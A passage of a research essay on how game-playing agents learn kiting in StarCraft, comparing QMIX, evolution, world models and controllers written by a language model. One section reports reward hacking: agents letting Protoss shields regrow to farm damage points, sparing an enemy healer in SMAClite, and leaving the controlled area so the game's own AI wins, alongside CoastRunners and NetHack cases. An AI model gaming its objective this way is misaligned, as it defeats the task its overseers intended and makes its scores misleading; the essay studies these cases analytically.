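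That last rule slightly penalized retreating into open space. In the main scenario, three goliaths, which are walking machines with guns, faced six zealots. For each hit point a goliath lost, the reward fell by the ratio of the two sides' total health, here 2.56, divided by 10. A zealot's blow of 16 hit points therefore lowered the reward by about 4 points, as much as eight steps into empty space, so retreating to avoid a blow was still worthwhile.

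At first the zealots destroyed the goliaths quickly. The goliaths then learned to run away, and the battles became much longer. Later they learned to attack as well, and the battles got shorter again. The goliaths won none of their tests in the first 1,400 training battles and all of them after about 3,000.

"Hit and run in all scenarios" doesn't mean that every unit could kite safely. A goliath kept to each action for 10 frames, so it stood still for at least that long when it attacked. If it attacked every 30 frames and ran for the other 20, it could stay ahead indefinitely only of an enemy that moved at no more than two thirds of its speed. A vulture is just fast enough to do this against a zealot, but goliaths are slower. The goliaths also relied on splitting up the zealots and killing one group at a time.

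The scenario with marines and zerglings is even less suited to kiting. Shao and colleagues list the zerglings as faster, so no marine can run from them for long. The marines learned to advance and retreat together in a line, which may well reduce damage but can't keep a faster enemy away.

### A map built around kiting

Kiting is part of the test in SMAC, where a separate agent controls each StarCraft II unit. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) designed some of its 14 scenarios around a particular tactic, taking ideas from challenge missions that Blizzard had released for players. On the map 3s_vs_5z, three ranged stalkers face five zealots, which are strong against stalkers. According to the paper, the stalkers can win only by kiting the zealots around the map and killing them one after another.

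Kiting is therefore required on this map, and an agent that wins hasn't shown that learning can produce an unexpected tactic, since the designers chose the units with kiting in mind. But its win rate is useful evidence of kiting. Samvelyan and colleagues tested a simple script that makes the whole team attack the nearest enemy until it is dead, and it won none of 1,000 battles on the map. This rules out standing still and shooting as a way to win, although it doesn't prove that kiting is the only alternative.

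The designers built little of the tactic into the agents. A stalker can move north, south, east or west, stop, or attack a particular enemy within a range of 6. It sees units up to a distance of 9. In the ordinary game, idle units return fire automatically, but SMAC turns this off for the learning side, so the agents have to choose every attack.

SMAC also leaves the cooldown out of what each agent observes. The learning algorithm has access to it during training, but a stalker in battle has to work out from its own recent history whether its weapon is ready. Samvelyan and colleagues compared networks with and without a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. The agents managed without the recurrent layer on a map with mixed armies, but on 3s_vs_5z it was crucial for learning to kite effectively. The hidden cooldown probably helps explain why memory mattered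 so much there.

The standard reward is less neutral. It gives one point for each point of damage dealt, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, then scales the total so that the maximum is about 20. A StarCraft II zealot has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, so before scaling, the five zealots are worth 750 points in damage and 50 in kills. With the win, the total is 1,000 points, three quarters of them from damage. However, the zealots' shields grow back, which leaves a loophole. The stalkers lose no points for taking damage, so staying alive helps them only by giving them time to do more damage and win.

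### How QMIX learns, and how reliably

QMIX is the algorithm that researchers run most often on this map. Each stalker has a network that estimates how much reward the team can still expect for each available action, called the action's Q-value. During training, a second network, the mixing network, combines the Q-values of the chosen actions into one estimate for the whole team. QMIX compares this estimate with the reward that follows plus 0.99 times its best estimate for the next step, and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference. The mixing network can use only non-negative weights, so raising one stalker's Q-value never lowers the team estimate. When each stalker picks the action with its highest Q-value, their joint action therefore has the highest team estimate too. In battle, the stalkers can act without the mixing network, each using only what it has seen.

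In the original tests, QMIX won 87 percent of battles on 3s_vs_5z. A simpler method that adds up the stalkers' Q-values won 91 percent, and one in which each stalker learned independently won 45 percent. Learning a shared estimate therefore helped, but the stalkers could learn to win fairly often without one. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because each is the highest median over five runs during the last 250,000 steps of training.

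Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) published newer figures for QMIX in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, using it as a baseline for programs that beat it. After about two million steps, QMIX won an average of 69.79 percent of its battles over three runs, with a standard deviation of 28.36. Each run ended with 32 test battles, so the wins per run must have been either 32, 21 and 14 or 29, 26 and 12. In both cases, QMIX won at least 90 percent of the battles in its best run and fewer than half in its worst.

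All three runs had reached 80 percent at some point in training, after about 1.6 million steps on average, so at least one must have got much worse afterwards. The results depend so much on the run and on when training stops that it is hard to say an algorithm "learns to kite" on this map. Zhang and colleagues also changed how far the stalkers could see. The mean win rate moved to 84 percent when they reduced the range from 9 to 5, and to 66 percent when they increased it to 15. The standard deviations were 26 and 43, so the differences could easily be chance.

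QMIX often lost stalkers even in the battles it won. In further tests, 52 percent of its stalkers died, and all three survived in only 14 percent of battles. If the stalkers always died in the battles they lost, they lost roughly one of the three in each battle they won. This is closer to the scenario in Uriarte and Ontañón's benchmark where hit and run wins but loses units than to perfect kiting.

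### Without the reward for damage

Zhang and colleagues also trained QMIX with SMAC's other reward setting, which gives 1 for a win, −1 for a defeat, and nothing for damage or kills. They again trained for two million steps and made three runs.

| Map | Win rate with damage and kill rewards | Win rate with only the final result |
|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z: three stalkers against five zealots | 69.79% | 0% |
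| 8m_vs_9m: eight marines against nine | 94.79% | 0% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z: mixed armies, outnumbered by one zealot | 6.25% | 0% |
| corridor: six zealots against 24 zerglings | 0% | 0% |

Without the intermediate rewards, QMIX never won on the kiting map, most likely because untrained teams always lose there. If every battle ends in defeat, the result doesn't distinguish a team that nearly won from one that did nothing. The algorithm does discount later rewards, so with a factor of 0.99 per step, a defeat at step 50 counts as −0.61 from the start of the battle, and one at step 200 as −0.13. But this only encourages the stalkers to survive longer, which they can do by running away without ever shooting.

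The reward for damage gives the agents smaller successes to build on. A team that kills one zealot before it dies earns more than a team that kills none, and one that retreats between shots may live long enough to kill two. None of the reward is for retreating itself, so the kiting is still emergent. But the designers had rewarded a series of partial successes that led towards it, and QMIX seems to have needed those rewards.

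QMIX also fell from 94.79 percent to zero with the marines, so the result is not specific to kiting. Reinforcement learning might still be able to discover kiting from wins and defeats alone. Two million steps may be too few, and a method that explores better might win a first battle by chance. Samvelyan and colleagues had already suspected that exploration was the bottleneck on SMAC's hardest maps, even with the standard reward.

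### Practising on predicted battles

A *world model* is a network that learns to predict what happens next in a game. Agents can practise on sequences it generates, which gets more training out of each real battle. Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt (2026) built one for SMAC in *MA-JEPA*. Their model predicts a compact summary of each agent's next observation, rather than the full observation, and generates sequences of five steps.

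MA-JEPA did well on most of the eight maps in the main comparison, but it had trouble with kiting. On 3s_vs_4z, which has four zealots instead of five, it won 74.0 percent of battles after 100,000 real steps, while DMAWM, another method with a world model, won 95.7 percent. This was MA-JEPA's largest gap behind the best method on any map. QMIX won no battles after the same number of steps, so MA-JEPA still learned quickly by comparison. Kaplowitz and colleagues write that MA-JEPA also did badly on 3s_vs_5z, with some runs close to perfect and others poor, but their results table doesn't include that map.

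They suspect that the repetition is the problem. To win, a stalker has to approach, hit and run away repeatedly, which may take many more steps than the five the model generates. The model's internal summary of the battle may therefore fail to capture the pattern consistently, which would leave the policy little to learn from.

 

The length of the sequences can't be the whole explanation, because the training adds an estimate of future reward at the end of each one. If that estimate is good, a retreat can earn credit for a shot after the fifth step. DMAWM's result also shows that a world model can support kiting.

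Another experiment fits the idea of a poor internal summary better. Normally, errors in predicting the reward, the end of the battle and which agents survive also help to shape that summary. When Kaplowitz and colleagues stopped using these errors to shape it, the average win rate on 3s_vs_4z fell and the runs varied much more, while results on a map with mixed armies improved. Training with longer sequences would test their hypothesis directly. If it is right, results should improve more on the kiting maps than on the others.

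### A reward at every step or one score per battle

In a battle of 200 steps, three stalkers make 600 decisions. Evolution would get a single score for all of them, while QMIX gets a reward after every step, which shows when the damage happened. It is still difficult to assign some of the credit for a shot to the retreat that made it possible.

Shao and colleagues did this with eligibility traces, which Wender and Watson had also tried. The algorithm keeps a fading record of recent actions, and each new reward changes the value of all of them. With their settings, an action's share of the credit is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with each step that passes. If a goliath retreats for two steps and then fires, the first step of the retreat gets about 52 percent as much credit as the shot. An action ten steps before the shot gets less than 4 percent as much. A step in the wrong direction also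 gets credit if a shot happens to follow, so the algorithm needs many battles to separate useful retreats from useless ones.

Rewarding an agent at every step can also help it stop running away. After 1,000 battles, each goliath still picked a random action about 1.6 percent of the time, and one in nine of those actions was an attack. In a battle that reached the limit of 1,000 steps, three fleeing goliaths would make about five random attacks. Any attack that hit a zealot earned points immediately, even if the goliaths lost the battle. In evolution, a fleeing controller that starts to fire a few shots often scores worse over the whole battle. Louis and Liu used two separate scores to try to avoid this problem.

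Evolution is better than QMIX at keeping a tactic it has found, because a good kiter can survive unchanged while other networks vary. The best fifth of Gajurel and colleagues' networks survived this way. QMIX keeps adjusting the same networks, so further training can spoil a winning policy, as happened in at least one of Zhang and colleagues' runs.

Neither learning nor evolution clearly needed fewer battles. Battles lasted at most 250 steps, so QMIX needed at least 6,500 of them to reach 80 percent. Gajurel and colleagues used about 50,000 simulated battles per search. Liu and Louis used only 3,000, but their controllers did poorly from new starting positions. The games, units and targets were too different for a closer comparison.

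Both methods also depended on credit for partial success. The Nevada fitness functions counted every point of damage, so a controller that lost after killing three zealots scored higher than one that lost after killing two. If the score had been 1 for a win and 0 for a defeat, a first generation that lost every battle would all have scored 0, leaving no basis for selection. QMIX had the same problem when it was rewarded only for the result.

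## Hitting and waiting for the score: the shield exploit in StarCraft

QMIX seems to have needed the damage reward to learn kiting, but that reward also led agents to a tactic that nobody had programmed or wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built or studied them, most of them told by those researchers. One comes from Mikayel Samvelyan, the first author of the SMAC paper.

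The exploit occurs in battles against the Protoss, the StarCraft race that includes zealots and stalkers. Every Protoss unit has a shield that attackers must wear down before they can damage its health. The shield grows back if the unit isn't attacked for a while. SMAC rewarded agents for damage to both shields and health. According to Samvelyan, the agents learned to spare enemies they could have killed, let the enemies' shields recover, and attack again, over and over.

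Samvelyan helped design the reward, so the account is first-hand, but it dates from years later and doesn't include the map, algorithm or score. The reward formula shows why the tactic could increase the agents' reward. Agents in a copy of SMAC also learned a similar tactic, and their score was measured.

### What the reward adds up to

Before scaling, SMAC's standard reward adds up over a battle to

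R = D + 10K + 200W,

where D is the number of health and shield points the team removes, K is the number of enemies it kills, and W is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Samvelyan and colleagues encouraged researchers to use this default in every scenario so that their results would be comparable.

A team can kill each enemy only once and win only once, but it can remove the same shield points many times. Let H₀ be the enemies' total health and shields at the start, H₁ what they have left at the end, and G everything they regain in between. Then

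D = H₀ − H₁ + G.

If nothing regenerates, G is zero and D can't exceed H₀, but if shields regenerate, G can keep rising until time runs out.

In this invented example, a team fights one zealot with 100 health and 50 shield points. The team removes 10 points per second while it attacks. When the team backs off, the empty shield recharges in 10 seconds. The battle lasts at most 120 seconds, and the team never takes any damage.

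Killing the zealot at once takes 15 seconds and earns 150 + 10 + 200 = 360 points. Removing the shield and letting it grow back also takes 15 seconds and earns only 50 points, but the team can do it again. After eight cycles, the team has earned more than it would from a quick win. The best plan is to repeat the cycle seven times and kill the zealot in the last 15 seconds, for 710 points. SMAC scales 360 points to 20, the intended maximum, and 710 to about 39.

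That calculation assumes that regrowth doesn't change the reward, but descriptions of SMAC differ on this. The program compares the enemies' total health and shields before and after each step. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), who present a lightweight copy of SMAC in *SMAClite*, write that SMAC subtracts whatever the enemies regain. *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on a learning method tested in SMAC, describes the default reward as the absolute value of the difference, which keeps it from going negative.

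Each description is right for some steps. If the team removes 12 points while the enemies regain 4, the reward is 8, so regrowth lowers the reward by 4. But if the team does nothing while the enemies regain 4, the difference is −4, which the absolute value turns into +4. The team then earns points while the shield grows back and again when it removes the shield.

| Plan in the invented battle | Regrowth ignored | Regrowth subtracted | Absolute value |
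|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the zealot at once | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Seven cycles, then kill it | 710 | 360 | 1,060 |
| Eight cycles, never kill it | 400 | 0 | 800 |

These totals count late points the same as early ones, but QMIX discounts rewards by 1 percent per step, and each step is half a second of game time. With rewards discounted from the start of the battle, killing the zealot at once is worth about 287 points. Going through one cycle first is worth about 260 if regrowth is ignored, 219 if it is subtracted, and 301 if the absolute value is used. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only with the absolute value. If the shield grew back faster, waiting could be worthwhile even without points for the regrowth itself.

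The example also assumes that the team can back off safely, which is often realistic in SMAC. Michalski and colleagues found that the enemy units follow a single order, to advance to a point and attack whatever they meet on the way. *JaxMARL* (2023), which includes another simplified version of SMAC, notes that the enemy units often don't chase retreating units very aggressively.

### A healer left alive

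In SMAClite, agents exploited healing in much the same way. Michalski and colleagues did not want to penalise agents when enemies healed, so they rewarded all damage from attacks and subtracted nothing for healing. One map gives each side a medivac, a flying unit that heals soldiers. A win without any healing earns exactly 20 points there, but agents trained with MAPPO, a version of the PPO algorithm for teams, averaged 24.63. The extra points must have come from damage that the enemy medivac had healed.

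Michalski and colleagues watched the battles and saw the agents kill the enemy medivac last, although it was keeping their opponents alive. The agents even stopped shooting at wounded soldiers to let it heal them. This was detectable from the score, which was higher than a straightforward win allows, but not from win rates, since a team can prolong a battle and still win it.

### The same rhythm as kiting

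Kiting and shield farming both alternate attacks with delays, and both can raise the score. A kiting stalker waits for its own weapon to recharge and brings the enemy closer to death with each cycle, while a farming stalker waits for the enemy's shield to regrow, which leaves the enemy as strong as before. If the designers switched off shield regrowth, kiting would work at least as well, but farming would add nothing to the score.

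Kiting and the shield exploit can overlap on 3s_vs_5z, the map that requires kiting. A team that spreads its shots over five zealots while running gives each zealot time to recharge its shield. The team may then collect extra points for damage even if it kites only to survive. If those points outweigh what the team loses by delaying, training can reinforce spreading shots.

In SMAClite, agents that learned independently kited the zealots on this map and averaged 18.1 points. A straightforward win earns 20, so their score is not evidence of much farming. When few zealots were left, the stalkers often stopped kiting and stood and shot. Michalski and colleagues suggest that they did this because it was easier and they lost no points for dying.

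Standing and shooting at the end doesn't conflict with SMAC's stated goal of winning as many battles as possible. Letting a zealot recover does, because it gives the enemy more chances to win, and the battle counts as a defeat if time runs out.

### When the score is the wrong target

Shield farming is an example of reward hacking, which Dharna and colleagues define as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Kiting on 3s_vs_5z isn't reward hacking, because the designers intended it.

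The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. Dharna and colleagues retell how an agent trained on the game's score found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20 percent more than human players on average. Like the shields in SMAC, the targets let the agent collect points again and again.

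The reason for NetHack's flawed score is closer to SMAC's. In this dungeon game, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom and bring it back to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that they can't learn from a reward for success alone, so researchers usually train them on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters there. SMAC's damage reward serves the same purpose as NetHack's score, and a team can keep collecting it when it should be finishing the battle.

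In all three cases, the game worked as intended, but the score was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted. Reward hacking can also happen when the score measures the right thing but a fault in the environment lets the agent get a high score without doing the task.

### Letting the game do the fighting

Dharna and colleagues write that, after the shield exploit in SMAC was patched, the agents "managed to break the simulator itself". But nothing crashed in the account that follows, by Samvelyan's co-author Jakob Foerster.

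Foerster describes early experiments without reward shaping, so the agents got no extra points for partial successes such as damage. The rewards went up, and the researchers thought their agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the program controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in AI then took over the units and fought well enough to earn the reward.

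Dharna and colleagues place this after the shield exploit, but Foerster speaks of the "first experiments", so the order is uncertain. The two accounts don't establish that the agents lost one trick and then found another.

Running out of bounds was probably much easier to discover than fighting. Zhang and colleagues' results with QMIX suggest that a team rewarded only for the final result may never win a first battle by its own efforts. Such a team can still wander across a boundary by chance, and if the built-in AI then wins, the learning algorithm reinforces the movements that led there.

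The designers fixed this by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over the agents' units. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the designers had instead penalised the agents for leaving the area, the case would have counted as exploiting the reward. But how a problem is fixed is a poor guide to what was wrong. Handing a learning agent's units to another program was a fault whichever fix the designers chose. Regrowing shields are a normal part of StarCraft and not a fault, even though JaxMARL's version of SMAC prevents shield farming by leaving Protoss shields out of the environment.

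### Closing the shield loophole

Dharna and colleagues don't explain how the designers patched the shield exploit. One solution is to subtract regrowth and drop the absolute value. The total damage score is then H₀ − H₁, which depends only on the enemies' condition at the start and the end, so repeatedly hitting enemies and waiting for their shields to regrow can't increase it.

SMAC offers this as an option. *UneVEn* reports that QMIX and a simpler method did about as well with it as with the default reward on most maps, and better on some. The paper suggests that the absolute value in the default reward may have hurt learning by rewarding agents when enemies recovered. More than a year after SMAC's release, it still describes that reward as the default, so this option may not have been the patch that Dharna and colleagues mention.

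Subtracting regrowth could discourage some useful retreats. Stalkers that stay away long enough for the zealots' shields to recover lose points, even if the retreat saved their lives. Michalski and colleagues similarly objected to subtracting healing because the agents lose points for something they didn't do.

Another option is to reward only kills and the win, since each enemy can be killed only once. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) compares this reward with the usual damage reward and one given only for winning, using JaxMARL's version of SMAC. But under the kill-and-win reward, a team that wounds four zealots and kills none gets nothing.

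### Did the agents do what they were asked?

One reply is that the agents did exactly what the designers asked, so only the designers were at fault. This is largely right as a description of the learning process, because the agents received only numbers and never saw the sentence in the SMAC paper that names the win rate as the goal. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about NetHack, where the agents had no way of knowing that camping was undesirable, so it would be misleading to call either behaviour disobedience.

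The designers also had the information they needed to foresee the problem. Their paper mentions that shields regenerate, and the reward uses an absolute value because regrowth could otherwise make it negative. They apparently didn't consider that agents might let shields regrow to earn more points.

Still, the mistake is easier to make than the reply suggests. Michalski and colleagues examined this part of SMAC's reward and changed it, but their version rewarded agents for keeping an enemy healer alive. According to Dharna and colleagues, experienced researchers expect most reward functions to have loopholes. They recommend distrusting a new one even after extensive testing.

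The reply applies equally to kiting. Agents that kite are also doing what they are rewarded for, so this can't explain why the designers welcomed kiting and patched the shield exploit. The tactics differ in whether they help win the battle, and Foerster's team found that a rising reward doesn't settle that.

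## Kiting rules written by a language model

Zhang and colleagues trained QMIX mainly as a baseline for a different method, in which a language model writes the controller as a computer program. The model submits the version that wins most often, so prolonging a battle to collect extra reward brings no advantage. Its programs kite, and anyone can read the rule in the code, but it is much harder to tell whether the model worked out the tactic or reproduced it from its training data.

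### From source code to controller

The model was GPT-6 Astra, working inside Codex, an OpenAI tool that lets a language model write and run code on its own. In each session it received a task description, a document on the format of observations and actions, and the environment's source code, which defines how SMAC computes rewards, what each unit can observe and when a battle ends. The model then wrote a program for each of four maps, ran test battles, studied the scores and recordings, and revised the programs. It could play up to 1,600 battles per map. Its instructions were to train no models and to test promising versions over 100 battles before submitting the best one. Zhang and colleagues ran three separate sessions.

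The language model plays no part in the final battles. Each stalker runs its own copy of the finished program, which receives that unit's observations, legal actions and previous action. QMIX's stalkers get the same information.

### Two programs that kite

The published program for 3s_vs_5z, the map with three stalkers against five zealots, takes about 40 lines. At each step, a stalker works through three rules:

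1. If at least five steps have passed since its last shot and a zealot is in range, it shoots the zealot with the least health and shields left.
2. Otherwise, if a zealot is in range or closer than 6.3 map units, it moves away.
3. Otherwise, it approaches the nearest zealot it can see, or heads east if it sees none.

To move away, the stalker compares steps in the four directions and mostly prefers the one that leaves the nearest zealot farthest away. All three stalkers rank targets the same way, so they tend to fire at the same zealot without communicating.

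The step count substitutes for the weapon's cooldown, which the stalkers can't observe in SMAC. Learning agents needed a network with memory to kite well on this map, but here a single counter is enough.

Five steps between shots is also almost exactly the wait a stalker needs to keep its distance from a zealot. Another of the model's programs gives the stalker's speed as 1.4 map units per step and the zealot's as 1.125. If the stalker stands still for one step to shoot and runs for the other four, it covers 4 × 1.4 = 5.6 units while the zealot covers 5 × 1.125 = 5.625. A zealot chasing in a straight line therefore gains 0.025 units per shot, or 1.25 units over the 250 steps of the longest possible battle.

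The model wrote a different rule for 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where three stalkers and five zealots face three stalkers and six zealots. Let d be the distance to the nearest visible enemy zealot and n the number of steps since the stalker's last shot. The stalker retreats if

d < 2.8, or if n < 4 and d < 5.7.

Suppose a stalker has just fired at a zealot 5 units away. The stalker retreats for three steps and may fire again on the fourth, unless the zealot has come within 2.8 units. In this shorter cycle, the stalker runs 4.2 units while the zealot covers 4.5, so the gap shrinks by 0.3 with every shot. Once the zealot is closer than 2.8, the first condition makes the stalker skip its shot and keep running until the gap has recovered. In a long chase, it would therefore fire about once every five steps, the same rate as in the simpler program.

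The retreating stalker adds up pushes away from every enemy it can see. Each push has strength 1/d, where d is the distance to the enemy, so an enemy at distance 2 pushes twice as hard as one at distance 4. A Nevada potential field with an exponent of −1 has the same form, but evolution had to find that exponent. The stalker then picks one of the four directions based on the total push and how close the move would bring it to enemies and teammates. If a zealot is very close and the stalker seems stuck, it tries moving along the other axis.

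### How well the programs fought

The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the win rates after Zhang and colleagues shortened the units' sight range from 9 map units to 5 without changing the programs.

| Map | With source code | Without source code | With source code, reward only for the result | Shorter sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.33 |
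| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 100 | 93 | 100 | 5.67 |
| corridor | 99.33 | 94 | 100 | not tested |
| 8m_vs_9m | 85.33 | 79 | 55.67 | 4 |

On the kiting map, the model needed an average of 19,409 steps to reach a win rate of 80 percent, while QMIX needed about 1.6 million. The model's figure includes the 100-battle test that confirmed the win rate. Those battles probably account for most of the steps, since killing five zealots by hit and run takes a while, so the model probably needed little practice before it had a winning program.

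The programs also lost only 8.56 percent of their stalkers, compared with about half under QMIX, and lost none in 74.67 percent of battles. These percentages work out to 77 deaths spread over 76 of the 300 battles, so the programs almost never lost more than one stalker in a battle. This is much closer to the "perfect kiting" in Uriarte and Ontañón's benchmark than QMIX's results, although a surviving stalker may still have taken damage.

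Removing the rewards for damage and kills didn't affect the language model's results on this map, but QMIX stopped winning altogether without them. The language model receives recordings of its battles, so it can identify where the zealots caught each stalker and change the rule that put it there. It can also use the recordings, rather than a reward, to determine that a battle was nearly won.

The marines on 8m_vs_9m are an exception. Their win rate fell from 85.33 to 55.67 percent without the intermediate rewards, and even with those rewards, QMIX did better. Eight marines face nine with the same speed and range, so kiting doesn't give them an easy win. Winning depends more on small details of positioning and shared targets, which seem harder to get right with written rules.

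### Programs fitted to one battle

With shorter sight, the program for 3s5z_vs_3s6z fell from 100 percent to 5.67 percent. Its stalkers could still shoot at a distance of 6 but could see only to 5, so the second half of the retreat rule, which reacts to zealots up to 5.7 away, lost part of its range. That probably isn't the only cause of the drop, because this map also has enemy stalkers, which can shoot from beyond the new limit and which the program's own zealots look for first.

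The program for 3s_vs_5z still won 93.33 percent of its battles. A stalker that fires at a zealot 4 units away lets the zealot come within about 2.9 units before regaining the distance, so the whole chase can happen within the shorter sight range. The enemy has no ranged units on this map either.

Zhang and colleagues also let the model revise each program once for the new sight range, using the source code but no test battles. Revising without testing was unreliable. It raised the mixed armies' win rate to 34 percent, but a similar revision for longer sight lowered the marines' from 97.67 to 71.33 percent.

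Changing the number of units causes a more basic problem, because the program for 3s_vs_5z reads exactly five zealots from fixed places in its list of observations. If a sixth joined, the stalkers would neither run from it nor shoot at it, so they could never win. Gajurel and colleagues' evolved networks avoided this problem because they took counts and averages as inputs.

Zhang and colleagues tested other army sizes only with marines. The model had to revise its program for eight marines against nine before it could run with other numbers, and it again did so without test battles. The revised versions won 94.33 percent of battles with ten marines against eleven, 13.67 percent with five against six, and none with 27 against 30.

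### Did the model already know the tactic?

Kiting is a coded tactic in these programs because the controller contains an explicit routine for it. But no person wrote the routine, and the reward doesn't include distance or retreat, which raises the question of where the language model got the tactic.

The model had plenty of opportunity to read about kiting. OpenAI's technical details page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives its knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026. In the 2019 SMAC paper, Samvelyan and colleagues defined kiting and illustrated it with a screenshot of three stalkers kiting five zealots, the same match-up as here. *SMACv2* also states that the map requires the stalkers to kite. Game guides and earlier research describe the tactic at length.

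The program for 3s5z_vs_3s6z contains a more direct clue, because the variable that determines whether a stalker retreats is called "kite". The model therefore associated this code with the players' word for the tactic, although it might have identified the tactic only after some battles had been played.

The sessions without source code support the same conclusion, since they also won every validation battle on 3s_vs_5z. The model therefore didn't need to deduce kiting from SMAC's code, which probably contains little about how a chase plays out anyway, because SMAC is a layer on top of StarCraft II. But these sessions still had test battles and recordings, and the model could have worked out the tactic from those.

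The prompt is not much help either. The version that Zhang and colleagues print doesn't mention kiting, but it refers the model to a StarCraft task description that they don't include. If that description used the standard map names, the name 3s_vs_5z alone could have led the model to reproduce the published solution.

The model most likely recalled the idea of kiting and worked out the details. The five-step wait and the distances of 2.8, 5.7 and 6.3 fit SMAC's steps, ranges and speeds, and they are not the sort of numbers a game guide would give. This resembles the early Nevada work with a coded routine, except that the language model probably both wrote the routine and tuned its numbers.

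### A language model in place of random mutation

Researchers who use language models inside an evolutionary search have the same problem, and some have tried to measure it. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, evolved programs for Car Tag, a pursuit game on an endless plane. The pursuer is faster than the evader but can't turn sharply, while the evader can turn instantly. The pursuer has 1,000 steps to catch the evader, and the only score, given at the end, depends on how long the evader lasted.

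In the most elaborate version, the search keeps an archive of programs for each side. It prompts GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model) with a pursuer, an evader, the result of their match and a few similar programs, and asks for a new program. Another model turns the new program's text into a list of 64 numbers, which the search uses to find the most similar program in the archive. If GPT-4o judges the new program to be truly different, the search adds it. Otherwise, the search keeps only the better of the two. The search runs until it has 250 programs per side.

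Random mutation usually makes small changes, but a language model can replace the whole tactic at once. Some Car Tag programs predicted where the opponent would be next, and others searched possible future moves. Some evaders created imaginary targets to hide beside or avoid. The best evaders were simpler. They estimated the pursuer's approach from its past positions and moved away from where it was about to be. This is a more careful version of the retreat in kiting, although the agents in Car Tag have no weapons.

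Dharna and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4o received only a previous program, with no feedback on performance. The best pursuer from this version still beat two human-written pursuers. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o's training data already included such controllers, from textbooks and public code. In their second game, which had no such published solutions, the version without feedback did much worse than the full search at finding successful attacks.

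Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, give a clearer example of search adding to what a model can recall. They used GPT-4.1 mini to write and mutate programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. The game's programming language is rare in the text that models learn from. A program the model wrote in one attempt beat an average of 1.7 percent of 294 human-written opponents, and the best of eight attempts together beat 22.1 percent. The researchers also evolved a separate program against each opponent, and together these programs beat 89.1 percent of the opponents.

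Even so, a typical program from that collection could beat or draw with only 27.9 percent of the opponents, so most had adapted to the opponent they trained against. Kumar and colleagues got more general programs by evolving each new one against all the previous winners. One of their examples combines two standard Core War tactics, copying itself and bombing the memory. Both tactics could have been in the model's training data, but the search may have produced the working combination.

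A tactic's absence from the starting program is much weaker evidence of discovery. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) describes programs that a language model evolved for a flag-capturing game. It highlights three tactics that the search added to the original program: players change roles during the game, attackers steer around enemies, and defenders patrol. However, all three are familiar from sport and video games.

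### Tests that could separate discovery from recall

The simplest test for kiting would copy the no-feedback version of Car Tag. The model would get the rules of the battle but no source code, recordings or scores, and researchers would check whether its first program already retreats between shots. If it does, the model didn't learn the tactic from the battles. But it could have deduced kiting from the rules, so this test would not prove that the model recalled it from training.

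Changing a question can help show whether a model has memorised the answer or is reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains why, using maths problems. A model that has memorised an answer may keep giving it after a small edit to the problem makes that answer wrong, and may fail when the same problem is reworded. A model that reasons should change its answer after the edit and still solve the reworded problem.

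Researchers could reword the StarCraft task to disguise it, removing the game's name, calling the units A and B, and shuffling the order of the observations. If the model stopped kiting, its earlier success probably depended on recognising the map. If it kept kiting, the result would be less clear, because a model that has read about hit-and-run tactics may recognise a fast shooter and a slow pursuer under any name.

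Researchers could change the correct answer by making the zealots faster than the stalkers and leaving everything else alone. Endless kiting would then be impossible, by the inequality in the first section. A model that reasons from the new speeds should look for another plan, while one that relies on recall may still write the usual retreat. Researchers would have to judge the first program each model writes, because even a model that started from memory would have reason to change its program after losing a few battles.

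Language models sometimes fail such tests. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters answered 74.8 percent of ordinary questions correctly, but only 41.2 percent when the questions introduced rules that contradicted real-world facts. A familiar form can also mislead newer models. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models questions worded like riddles but containing no trick, and they looked for a clever interpretation about half the time. A battle that looks like 3s_vs_5z, but that the stalkers win most easily by standing still, would test for the same mistake.

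The most convincing test would use a model that had never read about kiting, but removing every description of such a common tactic from the training text would be difficult and expensive. Testing a model on an invented game whose best tactic nobody has written about would be more practical. The other tests would cost very little, since Zhang and colleagues put the average cost of developing a StarCraft program from the source code at about $17 per map.

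## How to tell whether an agent is really kiting

An evolved or trained network has no readable kiting rule, unlike a program written by a language model, so most researchers in this field have identified kiting by watching fights. That works in obvious cases, but an agent that mostly runs away, or that moves in and out of range for reasons unrelated to its weapon, can look much the same on screen.

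### Counting what the unit does while it reloads

A kiting unit attacks when its weapon is ready and backs away while it reloads. To detect this, a log must record at each time step whether the weapon is ready and whether the unit attacks, backs away from the nearest enemy or does something else. The log can then be used to calculate the percentage of time steps in which the unit attacks when its weapon is ready, backs away when its weapon is ready, and backs away while reloading.

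In this invented 20-step trace, F means the unit fires, A means it moves away from the enemy, and T means it moves towards the enemy. The weapon needs four steps to reload after each shot.

T F A A A T F A A A T F A A A T F A A A

The weapon is ready on five steps, the first step and the four when the unit fires, so the unit attacks on 4 of 5 ready steps, or 80 percent. It backs away on 12 of the 15 reloading steps, also 80 percent, and never when the weapon is ready.

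| Agent | Attacks when ready | Backs away while reloading | Backs away when ready |
|---|---|---|---|
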